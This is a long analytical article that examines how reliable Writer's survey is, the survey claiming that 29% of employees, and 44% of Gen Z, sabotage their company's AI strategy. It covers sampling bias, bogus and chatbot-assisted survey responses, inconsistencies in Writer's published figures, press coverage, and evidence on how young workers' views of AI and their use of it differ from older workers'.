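| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure whether there is a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

This would help Writer's case if it showed defiance, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG take it as a sign that bans may not work. But the question went only to employees who use AI. Where an employer bans generative AI, many obedient employees presumably don't use AI at all, so the employees left in the comparison include an unusually large share of rule-breakers. Employers with a lot of sensitive data or a history of leaks may also be more likely to impose a ban. In any case, only 6% of employees reported a ban.

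The rules are unclear to many employees. In the same survey, 41% said that their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know whether it had. Of the employees who use AI, 56% had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. People in that position can hardly be defying their employer's strategy, though they may prefer not to ask what is allowed.

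A poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe had similar results. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 43% said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Some may have done so out of carelessness, since 58% of AI users had received no training on the security or privacy risks.

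People seem to use these tools mainly because they are convenient and work well. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. Nearly half (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Employees who felt more strain at work were more likely to use AI complacently, although the correlation was modest (0.31). An employee who uploads a spreadsheet to keep up with the work their employer expects isn't trying to undermine the employer.

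Writer's own findings support this. In the first survey, 35% of employees paid for some of the AI tools they used at work because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted, and 27% spent at least $25 a month. (The 35% who had put proprietary information into public tools are a different group, from the second survey.) Writer blamed the spending on poor-quality company tools, yet a few pages earlier it had listed the use of forbidden tools as retaliation. Some employees must have both paid for their own tools and used forbidden ones, and people who pay for AI tools every month probably don't want AI to fail.

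Allwork.Space likewise reported in 2026 that workers often turned to public tools because these were more effective than the ones their company supplied. Oliver Simonnet, a researcher at CultureAI, which sells software for controlling how staff use AI, told ITPro that employees look for alternatives when a company's rules become "a blocker rather than an enabler". If he is right, the rules meant to prevent shadow AI are partly causing it.

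### Avoiding AI and pretending to use it

Avoiding AI seems to be very common too. WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. Fortune (2026) reported that 54% of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work manually, and that another 33% hadn't used AI at all. The 54% could include workers who did only one task by hand in that time, which is far from refusing to use AI. Only 9% of the workers trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, so many may have avoided the tools where they thought a mistake would be serious.

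The Melbourne researchers asked people who never used AI at work why they didn't. Writer excluded such people from its survey, but their answers help in judging whether refusal is likely to be hostile. The most common reason by far, given by 58%, was that AI tools weren't helpful, needed or used in their work. Another 19% preferred to work without AI, 14% didn't understand how to use it, 14% said their employer didn't allow it, and 12% didn't trust it. People who use AI but refuse it for certain tasks may have stronger objections, but lack of need is an obvious explanation for their refusal too.

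A data analyst in retail described a similar mixture in Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*. The analyst said that "outright sabotage is rare" and that pushback was usually subtler. Teams left AI features unused, went back to manual processes, or ignored some of the AI's recommendations without a clear reason. The analyst attributed some of this to fear. One person's experience proves little about other companies, but it does describe what colleagues did, rather than giving a total from a questionnaire.

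Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* adds an act to Writer's 2026 list that the press release doesn't mention: pretending to use AI systems. A June 2026 survey of 1,005 employed people in the US, by the company Software Finder, suggests how common this is. Half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports that 13% admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand.

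Pretending to use AI is deliberate and deceives the employer, but it has nearly the opposite effect from tampering with metrics to make AI look bad. The company sees an employee who appears to use the tool and hands in good work, so it may credit the AI with work that a person did. Only 6% of workers in the Software Finder survey thought their managers accurately understood how often staff used the tools. A company misled in this way could conclude that its AI project was succeeding and buy more of the software.

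## How reliable the percentages are

### Who could answer

Writer and Workplace Intelligence excluded employees who didn't use generative AI at work, which removed most of the people who refuse AI outright. If refusal counts as sabotage, this makes the 29% too low for office workers in general. But it also pushes the figure up, because people who never use AI can't paste a client list into a chatbot or work with a forbidden tool, the two most common acts in the 2025 breakdown. Most non-users in the Melbourne survey just saw no need for AI in their work.

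If a third of office workers don't use AI and one in ten of those refuses it in protest, about 23% of all office workers would be saboteurs. Those proportions are only an illustration, but including non-users would lower the share of saboteurs unless at least 29% of them were refusing in protest.

Leaving out technical staff could have raised or lowered the figure. Vaughan said technical staff at IgniteTech were the most reluctant to use AI, so including them might have raised the figure. But developers at other companies may use good, employer-paid AI tools all day, and they would have little reason to resist AI or look for other tools.

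The equal quotas for six departments cause a similar problem. Writer doesn't mention weighting the answers to match the real workforce, so lawyers as a group probably counted for as much as salespeople. This would have lowered the overall percentage if lawyers are unusually careful with company data, or raised it if they are unusually hostile to AI. Figures for each department would help, but Writer's press release and article don't include any.

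### Margins of error

A margin of error is how far a random sample's figure is likely to be from the true one. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 29% of 1,200 employees, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 26% to 32%.

The 44% figure for Gen Z employees is based on far fewer people than the figure for all employees. Writer reports that Gen Z made up 20% of all 2,400 respondents, including executives, so at most 480 Gen Z employees answered. If Gen Z also made up 20% of the 1,200 employees, about 240 did.

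| | If 480 Gen Z employees answered | If 240 did |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z employees who admitted to sabotage | 211 | 106 |
| Margin of error on the 44% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Share of other employees who admitted to it | 19% | 25% |
| Gen Z's share of everyone who admitted to it | 61% | 30% |

The true number is probably close to 480, because the lower number would require 240 executives to be in Gen Z, which by the usual definition means they were 29 or younger when the survey ran. If one in five C-suite executives at companies with at least 100 staff claimed to be that young, that would be a reason to doubt the answers.

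The 480 Gen Z employees made up 40% of the employees surveyed, so the overall result depends heavily on their answers. If they had made up a fifth, and the rate in each age group had stayed the same, the overall result would have been 24%.

Chance alone wouldn't explain the difference between the generations. If the survey included 480 Gen Z employees, the gap is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If it included 240, the gap is 19 points, with a margin of about 7. If the 44% figure for Gen Z is misleading, the cause must be who answered or how they answered, which the margin of error doesn't measure.

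### How Writer found its respondents

All these margins assume that researchers picked the respondents at random. Writer's press release gives the survey's dates, countries and entry requirements, but not how respondents were recruited. Writer and Workplace Intelligence would probably have struggled to find 1,200 C-suite executives at random, in several countries and in under six weeks over Christmas and New Year. They more likely used opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a reward.

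Some companies disclose how they recruited their respondents. The design firm Gensler states that it used a third-party panel provider for its *Global Workplace Survey 2026*, which covered 16,459 office workers in 16 countries. Writer doesn't disclose this, and the omission is common. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* notes that the methodology statements for a series of opt-in surveys typically don't make clear how the respondents came to take part.

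Opt-in recruitment makes the percentages more uncertain than their margins of error indicate, because people who join a survey panel may differ from their colleagues in relevant ways. For instance, they might be more comfortable with unfamiliar software and so more likely to have tried an unapproved AI tool. A larger sample would reduce chance variation but not this bias.

### False answers

A reward also attracts people who don't answer sincerely. Pew Research Center calls them "bogus respondents" and finds them concentrated among those who claim to be under 30. In February 2022 it asked members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, a licence almost nobody holds. Twelve per cent of the under-30s said yes, compared with 1% of those aged 65 or over.

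In another Pew study, researchers asked three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels 16 yes/no questions about topics from high blood pressure to claiming workers' compensation. Young opt-in respondents were significantly more likely than older ones to answer yes to ten or more, though almost nobody could truthfully do so. Very few people of any age on the randomly recruited panels gave that many yes answers.

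The best-known case is a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, while Pew found 23%.

Pew's researchers suspect that some bogus respondents lie about their age to pass screening questions and get the reward. Writer's survey also screened respondents, accepting only employees who used generative AI, worked in one of six departments and had an employer with at least 100 staff. Someone who says yes to everything would pass the question about using AI and might then admit to sabotage.

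As a rough calculation, suppose that 12% of the Gen Z respondents were bogus, as in the submarine experiment, and that all of them said yes. The share among the genuine respondents would then be about 36%, still well above the 19% for everyone else. To remove the gap entirely, about 31% of the Gen Z group would have to be bogus. That seems high, but the opt-in poll's error on abortion was 25 points, the same size as the gap.

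False answers distort estimates of rare behaviour most, because a few of them can outnumber the true ones. Using an unapproved AI tool is common, so the 29% is less vulnerable to this problem than Pew's examples were. Falsifying performance metrics is presumably much rarer. People who ticked every box could account for much of the falsification included in the 2025 report's "1 out of 10 workers" figure.

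Established polling firms have the same problem. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, used YouGov polling to report that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. Pew Research Center compared this with the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples. In that survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were churchgoing Christians was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

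YouGov re-examined its church attendance data and found fraudulent respondents in the groups the survey had focused on, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. It had failed to apply some of its own anti-fraud measures properly. YouGov estimated that the fraudulent responses changed the main result by a few points, and the Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026.

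YouGov also said that fraud does more damage in groups that are hard to reach, because fewer genuine respondents are available. C-suite executives, who made up half of Writer's sample, are among the hardest groups to reach. The figures for executives, such as the 76% who called sabotage a serious threat, may therefore be no more reliable than those for Gen Z. Writer doesn't describe its fraud checks in the press release, though they may have been good.

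### Answers written by AI

A month before Writer's survey began, the political scientist Sean Westwood warned that AI systems could take surveys themselves. He had built an AI respondent that worked without human help, and concluded that researchers could no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints his abstract, which calls the threat potentially existential.

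Later evidence suggests that this is rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The rate was much higher, about 16% of 400 responses, on a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers attributed those suspect responses to old-fashioned scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, because the responses were poor and the chatbots they tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

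Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, paid for that study, made the detection tool and employed two of the authors. Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could check the tool. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and one of the two Prolific employees, said the biggest problem in online research was the quality of human answers.

Gordon also contributed to *Reply to Westwood* (2026), in which Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that the debate has mixed up people who ask a chatbot for help, AI agents that fill in a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that hold their own panel accounts. In their view, Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey, which is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel for months.

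A study that Prolific did not fund supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the 712,930 survey and study submissions they had made on Prolific. They had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the users made 64% of the AI-assisted ones. The rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026, a period that includes Writer's fieldwork.

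The participants were regular AI users, like the employees in Writer's survey, so the result is more relevant than one for the general public. It may still understate the problem, because Sehgal and colleagues didn't have the participants' histories with other chatbots. The researchers also call Prolific one of the highest-quality platforms, and Writer's respondents may have come from a worse one.

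Some researchers are more worried about participants using chatbots. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. But someone might copy a question to translate it or keep a note, so this is weak evidence of chatbot use. For Writer's survey, careless or dishonest respondents seem a bigger risk than AI.

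### Why the figure could be too low

Employees have reason to hide misconduct, even in a survey that promises anonymity. Someone who has leaked client data or falsified a report might not trust the promise, especially if the questions also cover employer size, department and seniority. Writer doesn't state in its methodology note what it promised respondents about anonymity.

Sehgal and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on how far people under-report their use of AI. They asked 504 Prolific workers outright whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the platform, and 11% said yes. They gave another 1,996 workers a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Only some of the lists include the sensitive statement, and researchers compare the average counts to estimate how many people it applies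 to. This method gave 14%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

Among the 408 people whose histories the researchers could see, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. Everyone in that sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 63% of the surveyed workers. If those 63% behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes when asked directly, but only 11% did.

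Hiding individual answers made little difference, so embarrassment probably wasn't the main reason people underreported their ChatGPT use. Most of the observed users had relied on ChatGPT for fewer than 2% of their submissions, and many may have forgotten using it or not thought of it as help. Office workers could forget one upload to a public chatbot just as easily. If so, the 29% may be well below the share who have done at least one of the acts on Writer's list.

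Faulty memory matters less for deliberate sabotage, because someone who falsified figures to make an AI tool look bad is unlikely to have forgotten it. That person could still deny it for fear of being found out, while a bogus respondent who had done nothing might claim to have done it. The first error would lower the reported percentage and the second would raise it, but they may not cancel out.

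### The trend from 2025 to 2026

The fall from 31% to 29% would be weak evidence of a real change even if the two surveys had covered the same countries. With random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.1 points, so two surveys of an unchanged population could easily differ by 2 points.

The mix of AI users probably changed as well. In the first survey, 81% of the employees had been using generative AI at work for a year or less, according to Writer's full report. As the technology spreads, a survey limited to AI users also includes people who took it up later, perhaps because their employer insisted. A survey in 2026 could therefore include more people who are reluctant to use AI than a survey in 2024, even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

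The evidence for a rise among Gen Z is weaker still. EMARKETER compared the 44% with 41% the year before, as if both figures were for Gen Z alone. Writer had encouraged that reading in its first press release, but its full report twice gives 41% as the figure for millennials and Gen Z together, and attributes it to Gen Z alone only in a large-print callout.

The joint version, in which the 41% covers millennials and Gen Z together, is probably right. Workplace Insight's account of the first survey compares that figure with 23% of older employees, which makes sense if the whole sample was divided into two groups. Virtualization Review printed both versions a few paragraphs apart without mentioning that they conflict.

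If the first survey's 41% covers both generations, the share for Gen Z alone could have been higher or lower than the second survey's 44%, so it may have fallen between the surveys. Writer could settle this by publishing the Gen Z figure for the first survey or the combined figure for the second.

### Differences between Writer's own pages

Writer published the results in a press release, an article and a page for downloading the report. The 29% figure is the same in all three, but several other results differ.

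| Subject | Press release and article | Download page |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | US, UK, Ireland, Benelux, France, Germany (press release) | US, UK, France, Germany, Australia |
| Executives who doubt they could stop a rogue AI agent | 35% | 23% |
| Chief executives who fear losing their job over AI | 64% | 61% |
| Who the 97% who benefit from AI are | Executives | Employees |

The wording about a rogue agent varies as well. In the press release, Writer says that 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could shut one down if it were causing damage. In the article, Writer says that the 35% couldn't do so immediately, which is a stronger claim. On the download page, the figure is 23%. That could be the share who gave a more pessimistic answer, or it could be a copying mistake, since the same page also lists 23% as the share of executives who reported a significant return from AI agents.

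On its download page, Writer states that 97% of employees benefit from AI personally, and contrasts this with the 23% of companies that see a significant return. The 97% seems to be the figure for AI agents, not for AI in general. EMARKETER reports that 86% of employees said they had benefited from AI, and that 97% of workers said they were benefiting from AI agents. Only about half of the employees used agents, according to Writer's article.

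This overstates the contrast. Both figures appear to be about agents, although Writer presents the first as about AI in general. For generative AI, the figures would be 86% of employees and 29% of executives. That gap is still wide, at 57 points instead of 74, so Writer's argument that individual gains don't reach the company would hold.

None of these errors changes the sabotage figure, and a three-point difference in the figure for chief executives' fears hardly matters. But Writer missed easily caught mistakes on a page where it promises "clear data about what's happening right now". That is some reason to be cautious about the results that only Writer can check, including how it counted saboteurs.

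Writer also describes the saboteurs inconsistently. In the press release, it says they "admit to sabotaging" the strategy, which could mean they did it once. On the download page, it says they are "actively sabotaging" it, which suggests they are still doing so.

### Publicity

Workplace Intelligence is open about the purpose of its surveys. In its *About Us*, the agency offers to develop and promote content that brings its clients publicity and "marketing leads", meaning potential customers. According to its *Research Campaigns*, the agency handles everything from questionnaire design to the press release, and clients take part throughout to get "the strongest results possible". That phrase could refer to sound research or to striking numbers, and clients paying for publicity would presumably want both.

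In a testimonial in the case study by Workplace Intelligence, Writer's vice president of communications and content credits the agency with earning attention and "driving lead velocity", which means bringing in potential customers faster. The vice president says their last survey together brought more than 100 media hits and 1.2 billion impressions in four weeks. Impressions are usually an estimate of how many times people could have seen something, so the number of people who read about the survey will be much smaller.

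The agency lists the coverage under "Business Results", with seven entries from *Fortune* and others from *Forbes*, *Newsweek* and *Harvard Business Review*. To spread the figures further, Writer gives everyone who downloads the report an AI tool that can find statistics for board presentations.

A company can influence how its survey is reported without altering any answers. A long questionnaire produces dozens of percentages, and the company can choose which to publicise and what to call them. If Writer had labelled the same figures "use of unapproved AI tools", far fewer journalists would have written about them.

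Writer may not have expected sabotage to become the survey's best-known result. The two key findings in the agency's case study concern layoffs and executives' difficulties with AI. Journalists did much to make the sabotage result well known.

### How the finding changed in the press

Some of the changes were small slips. Angelo's article has "performance reviews" in place of "metrics", which would mean interfering with judgements about people instead of measurements of a tool. It also has "low-output work" where Writer's earlier report had "low-quality outputs", which suggests that employees slowed down instead of spoiling the results.

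A change to the motive mattered more. In the 2025 report, Writer described tampering with metrics as a way to make AI look bad, but did not say this about producing poor output. Angelo said it about both. UC Today's *Gen Z workers sabotaging enterprise AI rollout* describes workers producing poor outputs "to discredit the technology". The full 2026 report may have led to this reading, but Wilkins, who quotes that report, described employees who only left poor output unfixed.

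Accounts of the survey also tended to describe a broader group than the one surveyed. UC Today reported the 29% as a share of "enterprise employees" without mentioning that all the respondents used AI. Workplace Insight called the survey global, though it said the respondents were in Europe and North America.

State of Brand's *Companies Rolled Out AI With a Layoff Threat Attached* made the strongest claim. It says the 29% were working against their company's strategy "on purpose", rather than ignoring AI or dragging their feet, and it lists using unapproved applications as one of the ways they did it. The published results can't support that, because Writer hasn't shown that the people who used those applications meant any harm.

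State of Brand also contrasts the employees' admissions with hypothetical risks "flagged by a security vendor trying to sell you something". But Writer has a commercial interest too. It sells an enterprise AI platform, and in the press release that announced the 29%, one of its executives says that "companies need enterprise AI platforms".

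## Whether Gen Z resists workplace AI more than older workers

Attitudes to AI, how much people use it, how open they are about using it, and acts against an employer need separate evidence. A person can dislike AI and use it every day, or like it and hide their use from a manager. The difference between young and older workers is also much larger on some of these measures than on others. Some journalists nevertheless treat Writer's 44% figure for sabotage as another sign that young people dislike AI. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026), for example, cites a Gallup poll in which 18% of Gen Z felt hopeful about AI and then moves directly to the sabotage finding.

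Seramount, which sells talent services to employers, covered the first three in one survey. In June 2026 it questioned more than 1,800 white-collar workers at US companies with at least 500 staff. They came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research institute NORC recruits at random. Seramount counted workers aged 29 and under as Gen Z. It released the results on 19 November. The figures below come from *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026).

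| Seramount survey, June 2026 | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to develop or improve their AI skills | 18% | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| Use AI in their current job | 58% | 63% | 67% | 60% |
| Worry that using AI could lead others to question their skills | 22% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Gen Z workers were about half as likely as millennials to want AI skills and about twice as likely to worry about how AI made them look. Yet they used AI almost as much as everyone else.

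### Attitudes to AI

Some young workers may show little interest in AI skills because they think they already have enough, rather than because they dislike AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel. It found that 31% of people under 30 were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 12% of those aged 50 to 64. But only 30% of Seramount's Gen Z respondents thought AI helped them work more efficiently, compared with roughly half of their older colleagues.

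Pew also asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 35% of those aged 65 or over. Part of that difference arises because older people were more often unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, 52% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 43% or 44% of each older group. That gap of eight or nine points is much smaller than the 19 to 25 points between Gen Z and other employees in Writer's survey. The age groups hardly differed on whether AI was advancing too quickly.

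The age gap is wider on some questions. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* cites a September 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, about 20 points more than among adults 65 and over.

The 18% who felt hopeful come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a study with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. Hopefulness had fallen nine points in a year, and more respondents felt curious (49%), anxious (42%) or angry (31%) than hopeful. But 656 of them were still at school, and Gallup did not ask older people the same questions. Hopefulness was also much more common among daily users of AI (38%) than among those who never used it (2%). Since Writer surveyed only people who used AI at work, its Gen Z respondents probably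 liked AI more than Gallup's did.

Gallup's results for Gen Z workers are more relevant. Of these workers, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% the year before, and only 15% thought the reverse. However, these results don't measure how they behave at work.

### How much young workers use AI

Employees under 30 seem to use AI about as much as colleagues in their thirties and forties. In Pew's survey, 41% of employed people under 30 used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49 and 29% of those aged 50 to 64. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), based on a poll of 1,245 US adults in April 2025, found similar rates of daily use at work among people aged 18 to 29, 30 to 44 and 45 to 59. Young people more often work in shops and restaurants, where chatbots have fewer uses, so young office staff could use AI more than older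 office staff without this showing in figures for all workers. But Seramount surveyed only white-collar workers and did not find higher use among the young.

*Bridging the Generational AI Gap* (Jolles and Lordan, 2025), from the London School of Economics (LSE) and the consulting firm Protiviti, did find a generational gap in AI use, with 82% of Gen Z employees using AI compared with 52% of baby boomers. The study surveyed 3,031 people between January and May 2025 (The Inclusion Initiative at LSE, *Bridging the AI Generational Gap Appendix*). The researchers recruited them through LSE's and Protiviti's professional networks, partly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific. This method represents each generation less reliably than Seramount's random panel.

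Training may account for some of the LSE gap. Protiviti's *Beyond the Technology*, the 2026 wave of the same research, found that 66% of Gen Z employees had received AI training, compared with 40% of baby boomers. Among employees with training, 93% used AI, compared with 50% of those without. If training caused that whole difference and worked equally well at every age, Gen Z's higher training rate would put its AI use about 11 points above baby boomers'. The real effect is probably smaller, since people who already use AI are more likely to sign up for a course.

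Many young people use AI despite their doubts about it. In October 2025, researchers at the Wharton business school led a survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28, in partnership with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. The results appeared in *Harvard Business Review* as *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026). *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents said AI makes people lazier, and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. Since 74% of them had used an AI tool in the month before the survey (Fortune, 2026), at least 53% must have used AI recently while believing that it makes people lazier.

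Rogelberg cites Pew surveys as evidence that use has grown. The share of under-30s who use chatbots rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. Growth seems to have slowed recently. Gallup found no significant change in Gen Z's use between 2025 and 2026, and under-30s were the only age group in Pew's data whose use of ChatGPT did not rise in the past year.

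### Openness about using it

Young workers differ most clearly from older workers in how open they are about using AI. In Seramount's survey, 27% of Gen Z felt comfortable acknowledging that they had used AI for a task, compared with 47% to 53% of the older generations. Gen Z also uses AI slightly less, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in openness.

Employment Hero, which sells software to employers, surveyed 8,744 leaders and employees in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. *Why half of Gen Z feels guilty using AI at work* (Stan, 2026) reports that 51% of Gen Z workers in the UK felt guilty about producing work with AI, compared with 41% of all UK workers. Gusto, a payroll company, surveyed US employees for *Is AI Coming for My Job?* and found that 45% had used AI at work without telling their manager, with Gen Z among the groups most likely to have done so.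 Both companies have products to sell, but their results agree with Seramount's.

A young employee who secretly drafts a report with ChatGPT has adopted AI more fully than the employer knows. The employer loses the chance to check the output or copy the method. This secrecy is easy to mistake for resistance, but the employee has not worked against AI.

### Acts against the employer

Few surveys other than Writer's cover what young workers do against their employers' wishes. *Fortune*'s January article reports that one in six respondents to the Wharton-led survey had used AI at work even when told not to. Writer would call that sabotage, though the most likely motive is to get the work done. Because nobody over 28 took part, it isn't clear whether young workers do this more than older ones.

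Workplace Intelligence, the agency behind Writer's survey, has since found more discontent in a study with UKG, which sells workforce-management software. The study covered about 7,400 frontline employees (in jobs such as nursing, retail and factory work) and 1,770 executives in 10 countries. Blake (2026), in *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI*, reported in December that 58% of Gen Z frontline employees at companies using AI planned to leave because AI had made their work worse. Quitting isn't sabotage, and many people who say they plan to quit will stay. On other questions, Gen Z was only somewhat more critical than frontline employees as a whole. For example, 73% said AI had made their job harder, compared with 65% overall.

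### Why young workers might resist more

One explanation is that young people hold more of the junior jobs whose tasks AI can take over. KPMG found that six in ten Gen Z workers feared AI could replace their roles within two years, and CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds* (2026) covers similar results from the jobs site Glassdoor. These results are good evidence that young workers are afraid, but they don't show how those workers act on the fear. They might refuse to use AI or spoil its results. Pasting client data into ChatGPT is harder to explain as a way to protect their jobs, unless it helps them keep up.

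In Lin's article, Jessica Reif, an assistant professor at Wharton, offers a different explanation. She said that younger workers have had less time to build a reputation as experts, so a technology that "blurs their own contribution" to their work can feel especially risky. Her remark draws on *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), a *PNAS* paper that reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had other help or whose description didn't mention help. In a hiring experiment, managers who seldom used AI favoured candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often favoured candidates who used it daily.

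In these experiments, the penalty for using AI was no different for an employee aged 25 than for one over 40, as Reif explained in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code and varied only what they said about how its author had written it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

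Reif's point is that a senior employee has a record of results that can later outweigh a colleague's doubts, while someone hired last year does not. This interpretation sounds right, but the experiments did not measure it.

Young people may also expect to be judged because they judge others. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent, and this effect was stronger among younger participants, largely regardless of the doctor's own characteristics. The participants were assessing doctors rather than colleagues, but if most of a young employee's friends think that AI makes people lazy, keeping quiet about using it is a sensible precaution. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping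 Behaviour* presents evidence that people also see colleagues who work with AI as dependent on it and help them less. Losing that help would do the most harm to employees who are still learning their jobs.

Many workers also want stricter rules for juniors. In an August 2026 survey with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 35% of workers would prohibit junior staff from using AI at all, and only 9% would let them use it without restrictions. Yet SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, found in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) that 45% of entry-level and early-career staff felt pressure to use AI, a higher share than at any other career stage. Companies may well be pushing new employees to use AI while their coworkers discourage it.

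Fear of being judged explains secrecy well and could explain some refusals. It could even lead to leaks, if employees use private accounts so nobody at work can see what they are doing.

Young workers may also break more rules because they use more consumer AI tools. In Pew's survey, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT and 17% used Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that many companies supply to their staff. Among people aged 50 to 64, the figures were 37% and 19%. This evidence is indirect, since it includes students and use at home, and many companies pay for ChatGPT. But greater use of consumer tools explains the most common acts in Writer's 2025 breakdown better than fear or stigma does, and if it is the cause, part of the 44% would reflect enthusiasm for AI. The explanation is weaker if Writer counted only people who accepted that they were working against their company's strategy, and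 the 2026 figures suggest it did.

Finally, young workers may be more willing to admit sabotage. The evidence for this is thin, apart from the false answers that people claiming to be under 30 often give in opt-in surveys. Seramount found that Gen Z is less comfortable acknowledging AI use, but this is weak evidence against greater candour because telling a colleague is riskier than ticking a box in a survey. A list experiment like the one Sehgal and colleagues ran on Prolific could test whether candour differs by age. If older workers' estimated rate of sabotage rose towards Gen Z's when nobody could trace individual answers, candour would explain much of the gap.

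### Age, seniority and generation

Gen Z workers' attitudes to AI could come from their age, their generation or their junior positions, and each explanation leads to a different prediction about how long those attitudes will last. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the Wharton research, speculates that young people's attitudes to AI come mainly from a preference for immediate rewards, which is stronger in younger people. If that is right, Gen Z will grow out of these attitudes and the next group of young workers will have them. If the attitudes are particular to the generation, perhaps because ChatGPT arrived while many of its members were still studying, they would last into middle age. If the cause is a lack of seniority, a promotion could change someone's behaviour within a year.

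A single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of generation, because everyone answers in the same year and a person's birth year therefore gives their age to within a year. Repeating the survey only partly helps, because people get older, new workers replace those who retire, and AI improves, all at the same time.

Repeated polls give some evidence that Gen Z's view of AI is not a fixed generational trait. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, tracks the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who say that AI does more harm than good. It was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In 2023 young adults were less negative than adults overall, 40% of whom held that view. Only about a twelfth of this age group leaves it each year. Even if every newcomer in 2026 held that view and nobody who left did, turnover would explain at most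 about 8 points of the 11-point rise since 2025. It is much more likely that many young people changed their minds.

Surveys also define Gen Z differently. Deloitte's *2026 Gen Z and Millennial Survey* (2026) includes people born from January 1995 to December 2007 in Gen Z, so some of its Gen Z respondents are 31 and would be millennials in Seramount's survey. Fixed birth years let researchers follow a generation as it ages, while a fixed age range, like Gallup's, lets them compare people of the same age at different times. Researchers would need both to separate the effects of generation from those of life stage.

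Seniority seems to matter a great deal, and it is easier to isolate because some people in their twenties are managers and some in their fifties aren't. In The Center for Generational Kinetics' *National Study on Leading The Human Side of AI Adoption*, 80% of executives were enthusiastic about using AI in their jobs, compared with 68% of managers and 46% of employees. In the UKG study, 91% of executives thought AI was making frontline jobs easier, while 65% of frontline employees said it had made theirs harder. These gaps are larger than most gaps between age groups, although age may explain some of the difference, since senior people tend to be older.

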